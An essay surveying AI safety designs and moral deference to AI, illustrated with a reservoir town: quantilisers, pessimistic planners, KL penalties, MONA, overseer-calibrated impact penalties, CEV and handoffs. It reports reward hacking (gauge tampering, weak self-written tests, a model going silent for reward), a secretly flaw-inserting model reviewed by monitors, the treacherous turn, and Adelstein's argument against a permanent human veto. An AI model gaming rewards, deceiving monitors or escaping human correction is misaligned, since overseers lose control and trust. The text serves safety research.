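| Quantiliser, $q=0.01$ | 100% | 0 |
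| Quantiliser, $q=0.1$ | 10% | 11 |
| Quantiliser, $q=0.5$ | 2% | 6 |
| Imitate the source | 1% | 0 |

With $q=0.01$, the top ten plans are the ten loopholes, so the quantiliser is no better than the ordinary planner. With $q=0.1$, it does far better. But if there were no loopholes, the quantiliser with $q=0.1$ would choose plans worth about 12, while the ordinary planner would find one worth 23. The right $q$ depends on how common loopholes are in the source, which the designers may not know.

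### Where the bound weakens

The bound holds only if the objective never underrates a plan, though it may overrate one. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens otherwise. Suppose 99% of the engineers' plans have a benefit of 5 points that the objective leaves out, and the other 1% do 495 points of hidden harm. The hidden effects average zero, so a plan drawn at random does no hidden harm on average. But if the harmful plans score highest, a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ always picks one of them. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

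The bound also weakens over many decisions. If a quantiliser makes 10,000 separate choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Engineers making the same choices would run a risk of about 1%. Disasters that take several steps are worse, because the increase in risk multiplies with each step. If a disaster requires five particular steps in a row, and engineers would choose each of them 1% of the time, they would take all five once in ten billion attempts. If those steps also score highest, a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ takes all five every time.

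Designers can avoid this by having the quantiliser choose a whole plan once, instead of each step separately. The factor is then $1/q$ for the entire plan. But picking from the top 1% of ten-year plans improves on the engineers much less than picking from the top 1% at every step for ten years.

The quantiliser also never picks a plan that no human would propose, however good it is, because the engineers give such plans a probability of zero. A town that wants more inventive plans could use an AI system as the source, but then it no longer knows how often the source proposes a disaster. If the rate is one in a hundred instead of one in a million, the upper bound on the chance that the quantiliser picks a disaster at $q=0.01$ is 100%.

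Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a system that maximised this reward leaned over and fell. Quantilisers beat the maximiser on all three tasks, but the only clear win over plain imitation came from the strictest quantiliser ($q=0.01$) on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

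### Planning for the worst plausible world

A quantiliser protects mainly against a bad objective. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a planner that protects against a bad world model. It ranks its candidate world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best:

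$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models it keeps, and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. To apply this to the three theories about the town's dam, suppose a full reservoir is worth 73.3 points if the dam holds and −100 if it bursts.

| Theory | Probability | Fill the reservoir | Leave it low |
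|---|---|---|---|
| The dam is sound | 0.70 | 71.6 | 50 |
| Old repairs have weakened it | 0.25 | 56.0 | 50 |
| Water is eroding its foundation | 0.05 | −30.7 | 50 |

An ordinary planner fills the reservoir because filling scores 62.6 on average. A pessimistic planner with $\beta=0.9$ considers only the first two theories, because they are enough to pass its threshold. Its worst case for filling is 56, so it fills the reservoir too. With $\beta=0.96$, it must also consider the erosion theory, so it leaves the water low.

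A planner like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Before each action, the planner draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would score in that world. If the mentor's score beats the planner's worst-case score by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst-case score of zero, the lowest possible score.

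They prove that the planner eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the planner is never the one to cause it for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world model $\mu$. The proof imagines a twin of the true model that makes identical predictions until $E$ happens, and after that predicts a score of zero forever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no evidence can tell the two apart, so the twin always keeps the same share $c_E$ of the true model's probability. If $\beta$ is high enough, the planner always has the twin in its set. Any policy that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case score of zero.

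So nobody has to define the catastrophe or even think of it. But the planner's candidate models must include the true model and its twin, and the planner may need to be extremely pessimistic. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.1 and the twin is a thousand times less probable than the true model, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor choose every action for a long initial period, because the resulting evidence would raise the true model's probability.

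The drawback is that a sufficiently pessimistic planner leaves all unprecedented events to its mentor, including good ones such as the first cure for a disease as well as bad ones such as the first burst dam. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward. The planner learns to choose heads more than half the time. The proofs give no limit on how long such learning takes, and the full planner considers far too many models to run on a real computer.

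### Staying close to what people would do

AI developers already use a simpler restraint, the KL penalty, which discourages a system from straying from the original language model. That model learned to predict human text, so the penalty works roughly as an instruction to do nothing a person wouldn't do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this protection weakens as systems get more capable, because the original model only approximates people.

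Suppose the town's engineers would never open the spillway during a drought, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance. A planner that opens the spillway with that same probability has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the engineers, so a penalty for diverging from the imitator would be zero.

An optimiser can exploit such leftover probabilities. If the imitator gives a behaviour a probability $p$, making that behaviour certain adds $\ln(1/p)$ nats to the KL divergence. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the optimiser always do something the imitator would do about once in 22,000 tries.

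Cohen and colleagues prove that near-optimal behaviour can require only a small KL divergence from an ideal imitator. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator can't rule out simple behaviours, and "from now on, do whatever scores highest" is simple to describe. The KL divergence required depends mainly on the length of the shortest programs that describe the objective and the new situation. More training data helps only by making simple new situations rarer, and this happens more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

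They looked for the same effect in the language model Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, and it used most of this early on to switch to saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned half the maximum reward because empty replies counted as neutral. Another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of silent turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

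The experiment is small, with three usable runs at each budget, and silence is far less serious than a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues also note that the experiment doesn't test their claim that near-optimal behaviour is generally simple. But it shows a model staying within its KL budget while doing something human teachers rarely do.

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible theory of the demonstrator. Suppose the probability that the engineers would open the spillway is 0.3, 0.2 and 0 under three theories, and that they would otherwise keep it shut. The imitator gives 0 to opening it and 0.7 to keeping it shut, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If one of the theories is true, no action gets a higher probability than the engineers would give it, so a KL limit measured from this imitator is at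 least as strict as one measured from the engineers. Requests for help become rare over time, but nobody has found a practical way to approximate the method for a large language model.

### Approving each step

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that making an agent optimise less strongly overall reduces performance too much to be worthwhile. It describes a more selective alternative, which limits how far into the future outcomes count in training. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues call their version myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

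Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the reward that follows it. MONA gives the action at time $t$ credit only for

$$r^{I}_t+r^{A}_t$$

where $r^{I}_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The foresight comes from the overseer, and later results have no influence on the credit.

Suppose a reservoir agent could adjust a gauge today so that next month's readings look safe and it receives 50 points. Ordinary training would credit those points to today's adjustment, so the agent would learn to repeat it. MONA would reward the adjustment only if the overseer approved of it today, regardless of next month's points, and an overseer who sees no purpose in the adjustment has no reason to approve. The agent therefore has no incentive to learn a scheme whose steps make sense only to the agent.

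The published demonstrations include test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a program's tests before the program itself. If a language model writes both and is rewarded when the program passes, it can get more reward by writing weak tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that myopic training with approval can avoid this kind of multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents.

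The agent can still learn to fool the overseer within a single step. *MONA* argues that this trade is acceptable because single-step hacking is easier to deal with. Long-range optimisation would also return if an overseer began approving a type of action just because high rewards tended to follow it. The agent gets no credit for a good step whose value the overseer can't foresee, such as lowering the reservoir ahead of a flood that only the agent expects.

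Approving every step also takes a lot of human time, and in a discussion below Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano argues that needing people for every medium-term decision would quickly become impractical. He would have the system consult a person occasionally and otherwise predict what the person would have said. He expects its prediction errors to be mostly harmless, because predicting that people won't order their own deaths doesn't take a subtle grasp of human values. Yudkowsky replies that a system searching for proposals people would approve may find a deadly one that they approve by mistake. Christiano answers that nothing should be searching for plans that get past the prediction. His answer seems right for a system that only predicts instructions, but it doesn't cover one that ranks its own proposals by predicted approval.

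### Penalising large effects

Yudkowsky suggests in the same discussion that it may be much easier to build a system that avoids unnecessary side effects, and reports the large effects it expects, than one that understands everything people value. Such a system could leave the wetland alone without understanding why it matters. Researchers have tried to formalise this as an impact penalty. One version, relative reachability, penalises actions that make other states of the world harder to reach. Another, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises actions that greatly change how well it could pursue them. Yudkowsky warns that a naive penalty could lead a powerful system to reorganise the universe to keep its measured impact low.

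Designers also have to decide how heavily to weigh the penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the system runs. Several overseers, which may be weak AI models, score each proposed action $a$ and a safe default $a_0$. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores,

$$\Delta(a)=\sum_i\big|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)\big|$$

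where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. The system picks the action with the highest $U(a)-\lambda\,\Delta(a)$. It then learns the loss $\ell_t$, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that people will accept, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.3$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes nineteen harmless actions to reverse the increase from one harmful action.

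Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first $n$ actions is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations. It assumes that the default never does harm, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, and that somebody finds out after each action whether it did harm. If $\bar\lambda-\lambda_0$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, a 5% target guarantees only 16% over the first hundred actions, and about 6% over the first thousand.

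The method was tested on 300 real software problems. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it was secretly told to insert a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four randomly chosen files from the rest of the code. The minimal patch was the safe default. The last column of the table, calculated from the first and last rows, shows the result of choosing between the most thorough and the minimal patch with a coin weighted to accept as many flawed patches as the method does.

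| Rule | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved | Solved with a weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but it solved only one to four more problems out of 300 than the coin would have, so the reviewers seem to have added little beyond the calibration. Unlike the coin, the method doesn't require knowing in advance how common the flaws are, and it stayed within about two percentage points of its target when the flaws suddenly became four times as common.

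Caution reduced reward less in a text adventure game that records ethical violations. An unrestricted agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 15%, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the average reward was 55.5. With a 5% target, the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by an agent that always took the safest action.

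Overman and Bayati say their method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. This is because the update rule relaxes the system a little after every harmless action and tightens it only after it has done harm. That may be acceptable for software bugs that somebody can fix later, but not for a dam, which would have to burst before anyone found out that the penalty was too low.

### Can a plan be unusually good without being unusual?

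All these designs face the objection that a plan no stranger than a human's may also be no better. For quantilisers, the objection follows from the same inequality as the safety guarantee, because no set of plans, including the excellent ones, becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. If the engineers have a one-in-a-million chance of proposing a plan that would end water shortages for good, a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing one.

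One reply is that many tasks don't need a brilliant plan. If the engineers' plans vary in value with a standard deviation of 10 points and the objective is accurate, the top 1% are worth about 27 points more than the average plan. Arbital makes the similar point that systems that carry out limited tasks don't have to be as powerful as possible.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner with $\beta=0.99$ should be able to act on any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real, given the evidence. They hesitantly suggest that people "very often" fail to notice and use such patterns in what they have already seen. This argument is informal, and they have proved only that the planner eventually matches its mentor. Cohen and colleagues concede more, and expect their approach to allow performance that is decently superhuman but well short of the best possible.

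These designs work best where the gains come from doing familiar things more consistently. A quantiliser could schedule a reservoir's pumps every day as well as the best engineers do on their best days. But a new kind of medicine may depend on a step that nobody has taken, and these designs make such a step unlikely or hand it to a human. Designers can relax the limits by lowering $q$ or $\beta$ or by raising the KL budget, but this weakens the guarantee against disaster.

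## Deferring on moral questions

An override lets overseers correct a planner's mistakes but not their own. If the officials in the reservoir town give too little weight to the families below the dam, an obedient planner will efficiently carry out plans that do the same. Some philosophers therefore think that people should eventually defer to AI systems on moral questions as well as practical ones.

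The two kinds of question usually come mixed together. Suppose the planner proposes moving the families so that the town can fill the reservoir. How much water the town would gain and how healthy the families would be in their new homes are factual questions. Whether the town may move people who refuse to go is a moral question. Some disagreements that sound moral depend on facts. Two people who argue about fish farming may differ only over whether fish feel pain, and it wouldn't seem odd for one of them to take a biologist's word for it. It seems odder for someone who already knows the facts to simply adopt another person's verdict on what is right. The philosopher Sarah McGrath calls this pure moral deference.

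### The case for handing over moral decisions

Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, makes an unusually ambitious case for deferring to AI on moral questions. Writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), he argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He wants these systems to weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, rather than preserve whatever people value today.

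Developers can aim directly at honesty and compassion, which evolution never did, so he sees less of a limit on how virtuous an AI system could become. Such a system could also be far more intelligent than any person and fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

He also thinks people are probably making grave moral errors now. Nearly every past society did, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. His examples include the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never considered, and the possible mistreatment of digital minds (computer systems that have experiences). He doubts that advice from AI would be enough, because people tend to ignore moral advice they find strange, and many who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it.

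Moral errors could become very costly once people have the technology to reshape the future. Adelstein compares two theories about how to value a population. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. A critical-level theory counts an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some threshold. With invented numbers and a threshold of 2, the theories disagree sharply about two possible futures:

| Future | People | Welfare of each | Value under totalism | Value with a threshold of 2 |
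|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and happy | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Large and barely happy | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | −100,000 |

The large population is ten times better than the small one under totalism, but worse than having no people at all under the other theory. Adelstein guesses that a future built on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one built on the right view. If people stay in charge, he expects a future with less than a tenth of the compromise's value.

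The table is also a reason for caution. A society that follows no theory consistently is unlikely to create either future in its pure form, while a powerful AI system with the wrong theory might create exactly the one that the right theory condemns. So the case for a handoff depends heavily on the AI system being right, and Adelstein sets six conditions before it takes over most critical decisions:

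- There is strong evidence that it has no hidden aims, either because it behaves well when it could get away with behaving badly or because researchers can read its motives from its internal workings.
- It wants to find out what is right and is very good at philosophy. Professional philosophers could help judge this.
- It stays open to changing its values and doesn't try to make its current ones permanent.
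- Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which he thinks is not true of today's systems.
- It is intelligent enough for the decisions it receives, and immensely more capable than people before it takes over most of them.
- It has already made good decisions when less was at stake, for example in running a company.

### Votes, alien values and a beginner's veto

One objection is that a handoff would take away people's say in their own future. Adelstein expects nearly all future minds to be digital, so he thinks keeping humans in charge would exclude far more beings than giving AI systems political rights would. He also suggests a compromise in which people control the solar system and AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe. He finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because it leads to good decisions. He points out that people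 who know nothing about cancer have no claim to choose which treatments researchers develop.

His reply about digital minds assumes that they have experiences and that their interests count. Whether these assumptions are true is among the hardest questions that people might want help with. If people defer to AI systems on such questions, those systems will be deciding whether they should be allowed to vote.

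Another objection is that a reflective AI system might reach conclusions that people find repellent. Adelstein answers that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway. Only locking in current values could prevent this, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. If there are moral truths, he thinks they describe what people would care about after enough reflection, which gives people a reason to care about them now. If there are none, he thinks the AI system should act like a parliament of moral theories, giving each theory seats in proportion to how many people would hold it after reflecting.

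But people have more say in gradual change than this reply implies. Each generation can argue about the next step and sometimes refuse it. An AI system that works out the end point and goes straight there removes these chances to object, even if people would eventually have reached the same place.

Adelstein also rejects a permanent human veto, which he compares to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison is fair if everyone knows that Carlsen is trying to win and agrees on what counts as winning. With an AI system, overseers may doubt that it is trying to succeed and that everyone agrees on what counts as success. A beginner who thought there was a 10% chance that Carlsen had taken a bribe to lose might reasonably want to stop him from giving away his queen.

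Philosophical ability may be the hardest of the six conditions to check. Adelstein wants AI systems that sometimes hold moral views no human holds, but the philosophers who test them would have to decide whether a strange view was an insight or a mistake. In Forethought's interview with him, Fin Moorhouse doubted that letting AI systems evaluate their own philosophy would work as well as it needs to. They also discussed the risk that people would select against answers that seemed weird and lock in something mediocre.

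### Whether a reliable adviser is enough

Even if an AI system gave excellent moral advice, it might still be wrong to act on that advice without understanding it. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Hopkins distinguished two explanations of why moral testimony seems suspect. One is that nobody can gain moral knowledge by taking another person's word. The other, which he preferred, is that people can gain it that way but some further norm forbids them to rely on it. On his view, an AI system's reliability would not settle whether people may defer to it.

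Alison Hills gave a reason for such a norm in 2009. In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a trustworthy friend and believes her when she says that it is. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Hills thinks that understanding includes being able to explain the reasons and apply them to similar cases, and that it matters for moral worth, the credit people deserve for doing the right thing for the right reasons.

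An official who cancels the resettlement only because the planner labels it wrong is in Eleanor's position. If the town later wants to take over a farm instead of a row of houses, he won't know whether the same reasons apply, and he'll have to ask the planner again. He also can't explain his decision to the people who lose their water.

Defenders of moral deference reply that when someone relies on his own judgement instead of an adviser's, other people bear the consequences. David Enoch argued in 2014 that someone who knows a more reliable adviser should defer when a mistake would wrong others. With the error rates from the earlier track-record argument, an official who relies on his own judgement makes 15 more wrong decisions in every hundred than one who defers, and his moral growth may matter little to the families affected. Paulina Sliwa pointed out in 2012 that people often ask friends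 for moral advice and that we don't usually think less of them for it. Asking can show how much they want to do the right thing.

I find Enoch's argument hard to resist when the gap in reliability is that large and the town knows about it.

 

It is hard to know whether the planner's moral judgment is reliable. McGrath notes that we can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but we have no comparable independent way to check a supposed moral expert. Enoch's example suggests a partial substitute. A person repeatedly supports wars at first and later decides that they were unjustified, while a friend thinks them unjustified from the start. The town could likewise check whether the planner's advice matches what its citizens later conclude after long discussion, but this works only if the planner doesn't steer the discussion.

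### How much weight to give the answer

People can also treat an AI system's verdict as one reason to weigh along with their own, as Lange proposes. He rejects letting the verdict fully replace the user's reasons because he worries that this leaves users with nothing to reason from, as when a doctor sets aside her own reasons and accepts a diagnosis that the system doesn't explain.

How far a verdict should move someone depends on the adviser's reliability. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70% chance that the resettlement is wrong, and the planner judges it permissible. If the planner gets such questions right 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct, Bayes's rule gives

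$$P(\text{permissible}\mid\text{verdict})=\frac{0.9\times 0.3}{0.9\times 0.3+0.1\times 0.7}\approx 0.79$$

If the planner is right only 60% of the time, the result is about 0.39, so the official should still think the resettlement is probably wrong. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth. Lange's rule of withholding deference outside the domain where a system has proved itself therefore seems to rule out deferring on most purely moral questions for now.

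Under a related proposal, called epistemic heed, people use their own judgement as much as possible while paying close attention to the AI system's. They first work out their own answer, then study the system's answer and its reasons, and treat any difference as a sign that they may have made a mistake. One motive is Aristotle's idea that practical wisdom develops through use. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry that judges and managers who leave decisions to software will gradually lose the ability to make them.

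One objection to heed is that studying the system's answer wastes effort if the system is right. Supporters reply that people still walk to places they could reach faster by car, because walking is good for them. That seems a good answer for someone choosing a career, but a weaker one for a doctor with an emergency patient. Heed also does not settle the hardest case, in which the official has studied the planner's reasons and still disagrees. He is supposed to lean towards the planner when it is evidently superior, but on moral questions its superiority is in doubt.

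### When appearances stop counting

Believers in a good and all-powerful God have to explain why there is so much seemingly pointless suffering. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons for it that humans can't understand. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, finds a similar distrust of appearances in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics of Bostrom propose testing an AI system in a closed environment and releasing it if it behaves well. Bostrom answers that good behaviour in a test doesn't show that a system is benevolent, because a hostile system could behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he calls the treacherous turn.

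Sceptical theism can make it hard to decide how to act. Anyone who finds a badly injured child in the woods should call an ambulance, but people who think that such suffering may serve an unknown greater good can't be sure that they should interfere. Danaher argues that the treacherous turn, in which an AI hides its real abilities, threatens a similar paralysis, because even a self-driving car might be doing this. This might show that the idea is absurd and careful testing deserves more trust, or that people should be even more worried than Bostrom is and stop developing AI.

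Danaher criticises people who fear AI, but an official who trusts it too much could reason as sceptical theists do about God. Suppose the planner recommends flooding an inhabited valley. The official is horrified, then decides that so wise a system must have good reasons. In the earlier calculation, a terrible-looking plan raised the chance of a faulty input from 10% to 33%, because faulty inputs produced such plans far more often than sound ones did. If the official believes that a superior mind's plans would look terrible as often with sound inputs as with faulty ones, the chance stays at 10%.

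An official who also accepts the strongest form of the treacherous turn argument learns nothing about the planner from plans that look good. No recommendation could then change his opinion of the planner, so he would have to judge it entirely by its training and internal workings.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Designers could ask an AI system what people would want if they understood more, instead of asking it what is right. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this as the goal for a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

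Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

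Yudkowsky names three things that should make the system more hesitant. "Spread" is uncertainty about what someone would come to want. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when townspeople would complain whether or not the resettlement happened. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now what they would come to want.

All three should weaken a "yes" much more than a "no". Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the predictions became too chaotic, a young system should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

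A later account, Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reserves CEV for designers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI system a complicated goal. Arbital's version of that page also explains that they can't simply tell the system to do what is right, because somebody has to turn the word "right" into a question that a computer can work on. Adelstein's proposal has the same problem, because he would direct AI systems to pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is.

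CEV does offer such a question, but the designers still have to make moral choices when they write it. They must decide whose wishes to include and which changes to a person count as improvements. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated wishes revise the procedure itself, but the designers still have to choose the first version.

### The last judge

Yudkowsky's proposal also has a safeguard called the last judge, a person who sees what the process would bring about and can veto it. The judge can't edit the result, which limits their ability to impose their own preferences on everyone else. A veto could catch failures that any sane judge would reject, such as Yudkowsky's example of a system trained to make people smile that covers the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

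An ordinary person with a veto might reject a good future because it looked alien, or approve a bad one because its faults were too subtle to notice. Designers could instead give the veto to an extrapolated version of that person, who would know and understand more. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that this judge could inherit the same mistakes as the process under review.

In its main example, designers extrapolate a man called Steve, but they have misunderstood what a human mind is. The resulting judge is intelligent and knows it doesn't really come from a human, so it feels it has no right to veto anything humans have started, and it approves a terrible outcome. The real Steve wouldn't object beforehand, because he doesn't see the mistake either, and the AI system wouldn't object, because the mistaken definition is its goal.

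Designers might require the extrapolated judge to approve of the method that produced it. This could make matters worse by ruling out judges who understand what is wrong with the method. The designers need those judges most if the main process relies on the same faulty assumption as the method.

A judge offers less protection when it shares a mistaken assumption with the process it checks. Suppose, for illustration, that the process has a 10% chance of producing a terrible outcome and the judge catches 80% of terrible outcomes. The chance that one gets through is 2%. If half of the terrible outcomes come from an assumption that the judge shares, and the judge approves all of those, the chance rises to 6%, even though the judge still catches 80% of the rest.

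False alarms are another problem. If the judge also vetoes 30% of good outcomes, only about 23% of its vetoes will be correct. A team that feared a dangerous rival might then decide that the judge was broken and launch anyway. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes such a case and compares the judge to a seatbelt, which protects a sensible driver but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

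### Tests of AI moral reasoning

Researchers have begun to test how well AI models reason about moral questions. *MOREBENCH* (2025) uses 1,000 scenarios in which the model either advises a person or acts on its own. To judge the model's reasoning, 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, such as noticing a particular interest or avoiding a harmful suggestion. Another AI model checked which criteria each response met.

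The averages below come from the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering, or a summary of it where the developer hides the original. The models all date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the averages are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

| What the criteria covered | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Explaining the reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
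| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% |
| Weighing the considerations against each other | 47.9% |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing conflicting considerations, which is most of what a moral adviser has to do. Their scores also had almost no correlation with their results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning. Adelstein's argument assumes that more intelligent systems can become better at moral questions, and the low correlation is weak evidence that this improvement won't come automatically. The evidence is weak partly because the test counts only what a model writes down. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families, possibly because larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

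A high score also doesn't mean the model reached the right verdict. The researchers asked experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Not favouring either side is a strength in a test of reasoning, but it also means two planners could score equally well and give the town opposite advice about the resettlement.

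Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Three-quarters compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, often the judgements of paid online workers. Nearly all used scenarios in which the morally relevant facts had already been picked out, and only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. An AI making real plans would have to find such facts itself, for example by noticing in thousands of pages of data that a family living below a dam had refused to move.

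About half of the papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether those justifications were the real basis for the verdicts. This matters for epistemic heed and for Hills's kind of understanding, because an official who carefully studies a planner's stated reasons may learn reasons that had nothing to do with its decision.

In several studies, people rated AI models' moral reasoning at least as highly as humans'. Snoswell and colleagues cite Dillion and others (2025), who found that a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Such ratings show that people find the advice convincing, but a model that was merely persuasive could get the same ratings.

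Testing an AI system by its agreement with human judgements has a similar weakness. Suppose people are right about 85 of 100 moral questions. A system that was right about all 100 would agree with them on 85, while a system that copied their opinions would agree on all 100 and rank higher. If Adelstein is right that whole societies make grave moral errors, such a test would penalise an AI system for identifying those errors.

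Combining many people's judgements doesn't necessarily produce a sound standard either. Suppose three officials vote on whether moving the families would make them safer, whether greater safety would justify moving them, and whether the town should therefore move them. One official answers yes to all three. Another says yes only to the first, and the third says yes only to the second. The majority then accepts each premise but rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

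Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. It should give verdicts within the range that reasonable people accept, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. Testers can check consistency without knowing the right answers, for example by seeing whether the verdict changes when they change the families' names or the order of the options. Results on consistency have so far been discouraging. The town has good reason not to defer to a planner that fails such a test, but one that passes could still be consistently wrong.

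## When to hand over, how much, and to which systems

A town can defer to its planner on some decisions and keep others for itself. It could let the planner set the pumping schedule this year, give it control of the sluices next year if the pumping goes well, and never let it decide whether to resettle the families below the dam. At each stage, the officials need to know how much harm the planner could now do and who is really making the decisions.

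### Trust handoffs and decision handoffs

In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios of how AI might develop, distinguished trust handoffs from decision handoffs. In a trust handoff, AI systems could do grave harm if they chose to, and people rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, the AI systems in effect decide, as when an official approves every recommendation. Both can happen on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI model write most of a program trusts it not to plant security holes that he would miss. If he also accepts every suggestion that isn't obviously absurd, he has handed over the decisions too.

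Officials can trust an AI planner without handing over decisions to it, or hand over decisions without having to trust it. Suppose the planner writes the software that works a dam's sluices, and no engineer could find a hidden instruction in it. The officials still decide every week how much water to release, but they are trusting the planner's software to carry out those decisions. Now suppose engineers wrote the software, and a mechanical stop keeps the water at a level that even a faulty dam can hold. If the officials approve every schedule the planner proposes, they have handed over the decisions, but the planner can't burst the dam.

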